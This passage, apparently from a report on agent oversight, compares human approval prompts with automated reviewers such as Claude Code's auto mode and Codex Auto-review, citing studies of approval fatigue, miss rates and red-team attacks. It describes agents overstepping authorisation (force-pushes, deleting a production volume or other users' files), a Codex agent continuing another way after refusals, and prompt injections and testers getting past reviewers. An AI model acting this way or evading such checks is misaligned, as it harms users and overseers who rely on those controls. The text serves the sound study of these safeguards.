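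### Four ways to ask

Approval of each action is the most familiar design. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval requests during a task in 15 of the 21 production systems they examined. *Guardrails and human review*, in OpenAI's documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes one implementation. A developer marks a tool, such as one that cancels orders, as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the toolkit records an interruption instead of running the tool, and returns the pending request and the run's saved state to the application. The application approves or rejects the request, and the run resumes where it stopped. The application can store the state, so the decision can come as much as a day later.

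This mechanism guarantees that the agent pauses, but not that a person reviews the request. OpenAI's sample code prints a notice that approval is required and then automatically approves every pending request, so a developer who copies it has to add the step that asks a person. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", which means blocking the action if the reviewer is unavailable or takes too long.

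The agent can list the steps it intends to take and ask the person to approve the whole plan once. A plan shows how the steps fit together, but the agent writes it before it knows what it will find. At PocketOS, a sensible plan for the staging task would not have included deleting a volume, because the agent turned to that only after it hit the credential mismatch. Approving a plan helps with the foreseeable steps, but the harness still has to ask again when the agent departs from the plan.

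AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, contrasts two options in its Bedrock Agents service. With "user confirmation", the service pauses and passes the function's name and values to the application, which shows them to the user for a yes-or-no answer. With "return of control", the service hands the whole call to the application, which can then correct an amount, run its own checks, ask a person or drop the request.

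The last design is a set of rules written in advance, which typically allow a kind of action, forbid it, or require the agent to ask a person first. AWS recommends tying each standing permission to a specific command, resource or pattern of values, and never approving all future operations of one type. It also recommends that ordinary software decide how risky a request is. A language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent could follow instructions in that material to rate a dangerous request as harmless.

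In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they couldn't inspect and had little control over. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked users to approve every action that its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance.

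### The test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported the largest test of whether people catch dangerous requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

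The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two caught, and the other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
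| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

People also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. This is the clearest measurement so far of approval fatigue, but it may overstate the effect on any one person, because testers who reached 50 prompts could have been clicking through them faster from the start.

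There are good reasons for caution about the headline figure. Anthropic paid for the study and published it to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. The testers' own projects were not at risk, and a developer whose files were at stake might read more carefully. The article also gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the reviewer, so it doesn't show how much harmless work each would have blocked. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the main point about fatigue but also stressed the 11 percent that the reviewer let through.

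Some evidence from real projects supports this. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated reviewer. The comparison is suggestive at best, because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes and a model graded the harm.

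### What users do with prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An attentive user would do the same if only 3 in 100 requests deserved a refusal, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. They are evidently willing to say no when they care about the question and can follow it, though rejecting a plan may mean only that they prefer a different approach.

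Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Anthropic had already described this way of avoiding prompts in March, along with a safer one, the sandbox.

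Interviews with 18 software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) help explain why people click through requests. One interviewee said that answering every prompt defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. In a follow-up survey of 115 practitioners, 48 percent of those who answered the permission questions said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents probably overstated how careful they were, because if half of all users read requests carefully, more than one tester in seven would likely have refused a clearly dangerous command.

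### The trial of user-written rules

If people tire of answering, they could set the rules once and let software apply them. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond those tasks. For example, the assistant tried to buy a lounge pass, read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet.

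One group answered a prompt for every action. In the second group, a model handled routine actions and passed the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the person. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach that ran |
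|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 34 | 18 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Model handles routine actions | 44 | 10 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The written rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than prompts for every action (95 percent interval, 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group's safeguard, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Assignment was random at first, but Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. The original random sample had only 16 people in that group but showed a similar gap of 25 points.

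The rules failed mainly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most overreach led to a prompt, and they approved two thirds of it. Private information is the clearest case. A "never" rule would have blocked every unwanted reading of private data without hindering the day's tasks, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". It is unknown why they then approved more than the other groups did. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the trial cannot test that. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to whether a permission system works.

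### Why the two studies disagree

Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants approved 40 percent of overreaching actions when they had to answer every prompt. The two set-ups differed in almost every respect.

| | Anthropic's test | Yan's trial, prompt for every action |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid professional testers | 34 people outside the software industry |
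| Main job | A coding task, with prompts along the way | Supervising the assistant |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain description, with the amount or recipient |
| Requests to refuse | 1 per session | 7 of 18 |
| Approved | 86.4% | 40.3% |

Fatigue within the session explains little of the gap, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83 percent of dangerous commands even early on. The wording of the requests probably matters more, since people can see at once what "Read your private messages" would do but have to work out the effect of a command. The frequency of bad requests could matter as much. When more than a third of requests are questionable, people learn to look for the next one, but they don't expect a single bad request among dozens of good ones. Yan's participants also had nothing else to do, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done, as real users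 are.

The studies also differed in the kind of action, but that should have pushed the results the other way, because people sometimes want an action that oversteps their instructions. In the group that answered every prompt, 88 percent approved a phone call to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without the call, the approval rate falls to 32 percent. Some of the remaining approvals may also have been genuine choices, so 40 percent overestimates the mistakes, and the true gap between the studies is wider than it looks.

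Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Anthropic's conditions more closely match those of a developer who uses a coding agent all day, except that they lacked a personal stake. Yan's result is more relevant to consumer assistants that ask a few plainly worded questions, though people in that study still let through two in five of the unrequested actions.

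### How more questions can make an agent less safe

If every question uses up some attention, extra questions can do harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turned this idea into a simple model. A guard, meaning software that scores each action for risk, allows low-scoring actions and sends the others to a person. The person's reliability, the chance that they catch a dangerous action, depends on how many requests they have reviewed so far, written ℓ:

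r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the person's capacity. Up to C reviews they catch everything. After that, each further review costs two percentage points of reliability, until it reaches a floor of 20 percent. The expected number of dangerous actions that get through is

M + Σ (1 − r(ℓᵢ))

where M is the number the guard allows by mistake and the sum covers the dangerous actions that reach the person, each at its own place ℓᵢ in the queue.

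Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous, and the person can review 25. The 40 actions the guard scores as riskiest include eight of the ten dangerous ones. The dangerous actions are spread evenly through the person's queue.

| Questions asked | Dangerous actions among them | Missed by the guard | Missed by the person | Total that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
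| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 40 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 9 | 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The person's average reliability falls from 94 percent with 40 questions to 38 percent with 200. More than twice as many dangerous actions get through with 200 questions, even though a person has looked at every one.

Turan's own calculation used 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to be hard to classify. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64 percent of them to the person and let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57 percent when the person saw everything. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones that also trigger prompts. In a simulation, a guard that prompted the person for 88 percent of routine actions let the attack through 40 percent of the time when there were 50 harmless actions around it. A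 guard that prompted for 26 percent let no attacks through until there were about 100.

Turan states clearly that these results come from a model, not a human trial. The curve has this shape because the model assumes that people tire in this way. The shape also requires a guard that ranks actions better than chance. If the guard chose its questions at random, each extra question would still catch a little more danger, and asking about everything would be best.

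Anthropic's figures suggest that the example was far too generous in assuming a fresh reviewer catches everything. Suppose instead that the person catches 17 percent of dangerous actions in the first 50 questions and 5 percent afterwards. Asking 40 questions then stops about 1.4 of the ten dangerous actions, and asking 200 stops about 0.8. Fewer questions are still better, but the person stops very few dangerous actions either way. Reducing the number of questions is not enough if people don't understand them.

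### Showing the consequence

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts help. Eighty volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens, with 20 volunteers and 240 decisions per screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
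| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen quotes the instruction about summary totals. It then states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It highlights the logged events that support this statement and leaves the verdict to the reviewer, who can open those events.

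Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising them around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was a 7.9-point reduction, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Organising the facts this way made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several intermediate steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

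Detailed prompts take longer to review. Fifty decisions at the pace of the last screen would take about 28 minutes, compared with 14 with the short description, so detailed prompts only make sense if there are few of them. The volunteers also knew their job was to judge requests, and half of those requests were bad. If only one request in a thousand were bad, the benefit could shrink considerably. The screen's accuracy also depends on the software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, that software identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence for the other six. A confidently worded but incomplete summary could mislead a reviewer more than the command alone would.

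Zhong and colleagues let the command run first, so its effect doesn't have to be predicted. Their file system, YoloFS, holds all of an agent's changes in a staging area and shows what each command did to the files. The user reviews the changes at the end and gets prompts earlier only for access to sensitive files, because a leak can't be undone. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual prompts, with fewer interruptions. These results don't show whether a tired user would spot the damage in the final review.

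### Showing whether the action can be undone

Salerno and colleagues propose that a permission prompt should state whether an action can be rolled back, and how. Their survey respondents already consider reversibility. Of these, 69 percent were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 82 percent were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. One interviewee who was wary of deletion requests asked the agent for its reasons, preferred to delete the files by hand if the deletion was justified, and relied on backups and git for the rest.

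This is evidence that people want the information, but nobody has yet shown that a label improves their decisions. A wrong label could make decisions worse, as a list of the volume's backups would have at PocketOS. A prompt should therefore describe data as recoverable only if the software has confirmed that a copy would survive the action.

### Asking only when there is no way back

An agent can ask fewer questions by requesting confirmation only before irreversible actions. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) offers some evidence for this kind of gate, from tests of a failure in which a user wrongly accuses an agent of a mistake and the agent damages correct work while trying to fix it. The gate blocks deletions and reversals of verified work until the agent cites evidence from the project or the user confirms a second time. Across two models and four harnesses, it reduced this over-correction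 by about 72 percent. A written rule demanding evidence, with no gate to enforce it, reduced it by roughly two thirds. Enforcement therefore added little here, though it should matter more when a model ignores its instructions. The test also provides little evidence about human judgement, since the agent could pass the gate without asking anyone.

Asking fewer questions may not always make people more careful. Yan's second group saw 10 prompts, compared with 18 for the first, and approved slightly more overreach. Both numbers are below the capacity of 25 in Turan's example, so the model would predict no benefit at that scale, and Anthropic's evidence of decline comes from much longer sessions. A larger cut, such as from 200 prompts to 20, may well help.

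The rule also needs exceptions for reversible actions with high stakes, such as switching off a shop's checkout. For reversible actions with lower stakes, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. The user doesn't have to do anything if the action is fine, but the countdown protects only users who are watching.

### More answers than yes and no

LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, lets people approve, reject or edit a request before it runs. Editing lets them fix a request that is nearly right, which they would otherwise have to reject or approve with its flaws. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. These designs are part of a wider shift towards graduated autonomy, in which people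 review plans, samples or finished batches of work, keep individual approval for actions that are risky or hard to reverse, and relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable.

A system could treat a long run of approvals as a sign that the user trusts the agent, but Salerno and colleagues warn that users may also approve actions because they are tired or facing a deadline. It would be safer to measure how the approved actions turned out, including how often someone later had to fix the results.

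A refusal can be just as ambiguous. One interviewee, using Codex to fix a bug, turned down several of its requests. Eventually the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had tried to set. The harness had recorded refusals of particular actions, but the interviewee had meant to rule out the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to offer both kinds of refusal. To enforce the broader kind, a system would have to recognise when a different command serves the same forbidden purpose.

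## Letting a second model check each action

Developers have started to hand approvals to automated reviewers because software doesn't lose concentration after 50 prompts. Anthropic's reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did. The reviewer also has to work out what the user has authorised, and most of its known failures are mistakes about that authorisation.

The best-documented reviewer is part of auto mode, a setting in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the setting in March 2026 as a research preview and advised people to use it in isolated environments. In August it became the default for most individual and team subscribers, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions. The set-ups involved in Anthropic's 2026 evaluation incidents had no such reviewer, and Anthropic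 wrote that auto mode's safeguards would have added a layer of defence.

### From tool call to verdict

Suppose again that a developer asks an agent to repair a login page. When the agent reads a file or searches the code, auto mode runs these tools without review because they can't change anything. It also skips review for commands that the user's narrow rules allow. It suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the commands most capable of doing damage skip review.

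Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the review because, Anthropic reasons, developers can inspect them through version control. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including operating-system commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. The agent can therefore rewrite the login code without review, but the reviewer must approve the command that runs the tests.

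The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model reads the record of the session and gives a one-word answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. The action runs if the model allows it; otherwise the model rereads the record and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so auto mode uses the slower reasoning only on the rest.

The instructions tell the reviewer to judge what an action will do, however the agent has worded it. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer should evaluate the script's contents. The reviewer compares the action with more than 20 block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares. Finally, it considers what the user authorised. A developer who asks "can we fix this?" has not authorised a fix.

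The session continues after a block. The harness sends the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer route and not try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and prompts the person. If nobody is there to respond, it ends the process.

This limit matters because each new attempt gives the reviewer another chance to wrongly approve the action. If each attempt independently had a 17 percent chance of getting through, the miss rate Anthropic measured, at least one of three attempts would get through 1 − 0.83³ = 43 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a reviewer that has blocked one version of an action will often block the next.

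### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to persuade the reviewer to allow an action, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it. It also removes tool results, because they can contain prompt injections.

The agent itself still reads the results, so a separate probe scans each one first and adds a warning if it looks like an attack. To succeed, an injection then has to get past the probe, redirect the agent, and lead to an action that looks acceptable to a reviewer that never read the injected text.

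In Anthropic's tests of other combinations, adding the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The chosen design has a known weakness. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented.

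Delegation creates another gap, because an agent can give parts of its task to other agents, called subagents. A subagent's instructions come from the first agent, but they look like the user's own request to a reviewer watching only the subagent. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the record still shows who chose it. When the subagent finishes, auto mode checks its whole history, because something the subagent read may have redirected it. The first check can stop the delegation, but the second only attaches a warning to the results.

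### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic published the results for each stage as well as for the complete system.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage's extra reasoning removes about 810 of the 850 false alarms that the first stage would raise in 10,000 calls, which makes the system bearable to use. But it also releases some actions that the first stage had rightly stopped. These account for about six in ten of all misses on the real overeager actions.

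The range of about 9 to 30 percent around the 17 percent is a Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Anthropic would need about four times as many examples to halve the width of the range. The same formula gives a narrower range of 4.4 to 7.3 percent for the synthetic leaks, because there were 1,000 of them.

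The interval accounts only for chance variation, and the sample itself may make the reviewer look better than it is. The 52 actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this collection to tune the first stage, and systems tend to do better on examples used to tune them.

### Ten thousand actions

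Nobody has good measurements of how often agents attempt dangerous actions, so the table compares the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 0.1 percent of them dangerous, with one in which 1 percent are dangerous. The ranges in brackets use the two ends of the interval.

| | 1% dangerous | 0.1% dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions attempted | 100 | 10 |
| Blocked | 83 | 8.3 |
| Let through | 17 (9 to 30) | 1.7 (0.9 to 3) |
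| Harmless actions blocked | 40 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that were justified | 68% | 17% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because almost all actions are harmless in both cases. As agents take fewer dangerous actions, a growing share of blocks will therefore be mistakes, even if the reviewer's accuracy stays the same. The table's figures hold only if the dangerous actions in daily work resemble the 52 that Anthropic collected, and the harmless ones resemble its employees' tool calls, which come from a different dataset.

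Anthropic reported that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included at least one blocked action, and presented this as evidence that auto mode was effective. False alarms alone could explain that figure. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 26 harmless tool calls has a 10 percent chance of at least one block.

### "Clean up the PR"

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. In Anthropic's example, a user says "clean up the PR" and the agent force-pushes.

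A pull request (PR) is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to review. A force-push replaces the history of those changes on the server with the agent's own version. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) offers a way to test whether the request covers the action. The request covers it if a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised it. Under the paper's grading instructions, the grader checks whether the action was necessary, whether it would surprise the user and whether it crossed a stated limit.

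If the user wanted leftover debugging code removed, the force-push was unnecessary, because an ordinary update would do. If they wanted 20 untidy commits combined into one, it was probably the normal way to do that. Whether the force-push would surprise the user depends on who else has worked on the branch. Little is at risk if only the user has, but if a colleague added work that morning, a force-push can erase it. The user stated no limit in either case. A reviewer can't judge the force-push from the four-word request alone, and one that doesn't read tool results may not know about the colleague.

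The reviewer should block the action and let the agent ask the user. Anthropic already instructs the reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, but the reviewer still accepted vague requests and earlier approvals of similar actions as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

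Clear requests have the opposite effect. When *Ajar* (2026) put the instruction for an action in the user's own message, auto mode allowed every call. This kind of reviewer does little to protect users who ask for something they will regret. Anthropic has since made one exception, and auto mode is now designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, even when the user asks for it.

### Tests on ambiguous requests

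The first independent test of auto mode focused on this weakness. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files, and placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected a target outside the permitted set. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81 percent.

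Fifty-one of the misses were edits to files inside the project, which skip the review. That exemption is based on the assumption that project files contain code, but in these tasks some of them held live records of jobs and stored data. Among the actions that reached the reviewer, it let through 70 percent of those it should have blocked and blocked 32 percent of the permitted ones. The share of tasks that ended safely and successfully was 29.7 percent without any checks and only 32.8 percent with the reviewer.

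Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because they built the tasks to be hard. Their more useful finding is that the reviewer reacted to how risky an action looked, which is a poor guide to whether the user had allowed it. When the targets were in production, it missed somewhat fewer forbidden actions (75 percent, down from 88) but blocked far more permitted ones (35 percent, up from 9).

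In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewers in three coding agents on the same 128 tasks in November. The reviewers missed 54 percent of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 93 percent in OpenAI's Codex and 80 percent in Qwen Code. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule a reviewer needed to know appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files belonging to a range of tickets without saying whose files, but the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own.

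This changes how to read both studies, because a reviewer can't enforce a rule that nobody has stated. Much of the 81 percent is probably due to vague requests. Asking would still have been better than approving the deletion of a stranger's files. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted owner, environment and project, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

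| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing a reviewer's strictness alone can't achieve. The figures for Claude Code are based on only 24 forbidden actions, and its reviewer was inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds on the original requests.

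Stating the limits helped the agents even more. When they repeated the tasks from the start with the extra sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. But Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key, so every limit was correct and complete. Real users would have to come up with the limits on their own, and Yan's trial of user-written rules suggests that many would put off doing so.

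Neither a stronger model nor more information was a substitute. Codex and Qwen Code did no better with a more capable reviewer. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the new model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer at the second stage, and auto mode treats a refusal as a block. False alarms rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

Showing the reviewer tool results helped only when the limits were stated. In one test given to several models, adding tool results to the original requests left the miss rate at around 60 percent. With the limits stated, adding them cut the miss rate from 9 to 2 percent. Most of that improvement came from cases where the agent cancelled jobs by number, a type of case that Anthropic had accepted as a drawback of hiding tool results.

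Codex's reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately. Even with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. The reasons it gave usually included the action being small or reversible.

### What the text of a command leaves out

Even a reviewer that knows exactly what the user permits can approve an ordinary-looking build command with hidden effects, just as a person can.

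Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool with hidden destructive behaviour. They paired each task with one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Under auto mode, 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. On a second benchmark, with a broader mix of dangers, the figure was 14.8 percent. These runs used auto mode's rules with a GPT-5.6 Luna reviewer in place of Anthropic's model, so the exact rates may not apply to the actual product.

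The team's alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection. It then gives the reviewer a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and where it tried to connect. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer in Claude Code, harm fell to 6.9 percent on the hidden-tool tasks and 10.0 percent on the other benchmark.

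In Caper's own harness, the reviewer blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0 percent with it. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm about as much as observing them, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins because a prediction gave it no firm grounds for approval.

Wu and colleagues designed the hidden-tool benchmark around a weakness that Caper addresses, so it favors their system. Caper added only about half a second to each approved command. But it depends on keeping the trial run isolated. A command that deletes data on another company's server, as happened at PocketOS, can't be tried harmlessly unless that server supports trial runs.

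### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a reviewer called Auto-review in April 2026. It differs from auto mode mainly in which actions it reviews. Codex runs the agent in a sandbox, and actions allowed inside the sandbox run without review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer checks some calls to outside tools and requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as reaching the network or changing files outside the permitted folders.

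Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

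Auto-review also reads more than Anthropic's reviewer. It receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks of its own. It interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review missed 9.7 percent of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7 percent of prompt injections aimed at running hostile code or leaking data. When the injection test also included deletions and tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8 percent. OpenAI considers most of those misses too minor to block. The 9.7 percent isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, which was measured on actions from real sessions.

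To measure usability, OpenAI checked how often the reviewer approved requests that its employees had approved, and the rate was 99.1 percent. This is a weak test of judgement if people approve nearly everything. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

### Attacks by Apollo Research

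Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode. During a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

Apollo then tested the new version of the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. Across these attacks and the ones shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

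The unseen attacks are the better evidence, since Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the shared ones. If the original miss rate was 12 percent on the unseen attacks too, the new one would be about 6 + 0.02 × 88 = 7.8 percent, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to them. These rates apply to deliberately malicious attacks, so they can't be used as the miss rate in daily use. Apollo Research's own account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), gives no figures, but it lists what counts as a user's authorisation among the questions that developers of reviewers still have to work out.

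### Flagged sessions

The only evidence about harm in real projects comes from Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant a score of at least 7 on a scale from 0 (a reversible local change) to 10 (permanent harm to a whole company). Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. A gap remained at every severity level tested.

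Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so the result could be reversed across all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. This could happen if, for example, auto mode sessions run longer and contain more that looks suspicious. At the published rates, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would be harmful. Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged, so readers can't rule this out.

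Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may also have been doing riskier work. The result still has some value because it is based on actions that agents took in real projects and is in the same direction as the controlled test's result.

### The Trajectory Labs comparison

In July 2026 another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injections for Anthropic. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each against several models, with and without their reviewers.

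| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with Auto-review mostly reflects differences between the agents, not the reviewers. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode. An average success rate of 0.09 percent would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review had far more to stop, and it cut successful attacks by about 70 percent. These figures are therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI's reviewer works against injections than that Anthropic's does.

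Zero successes in 720 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent. The ten runs of each scenario resemble one another, so the cautious count is 72 independent tests, which gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/72). Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, without the protections in either company's browser extension. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

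Results from fixed scenarios are also weak evidence about how a check would fare against an attacker who studies one product. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* recounts that on 26 August a researcher named Rehberger reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that attacks can still succeed in auto mode.

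### Anthropic as judge of its own product

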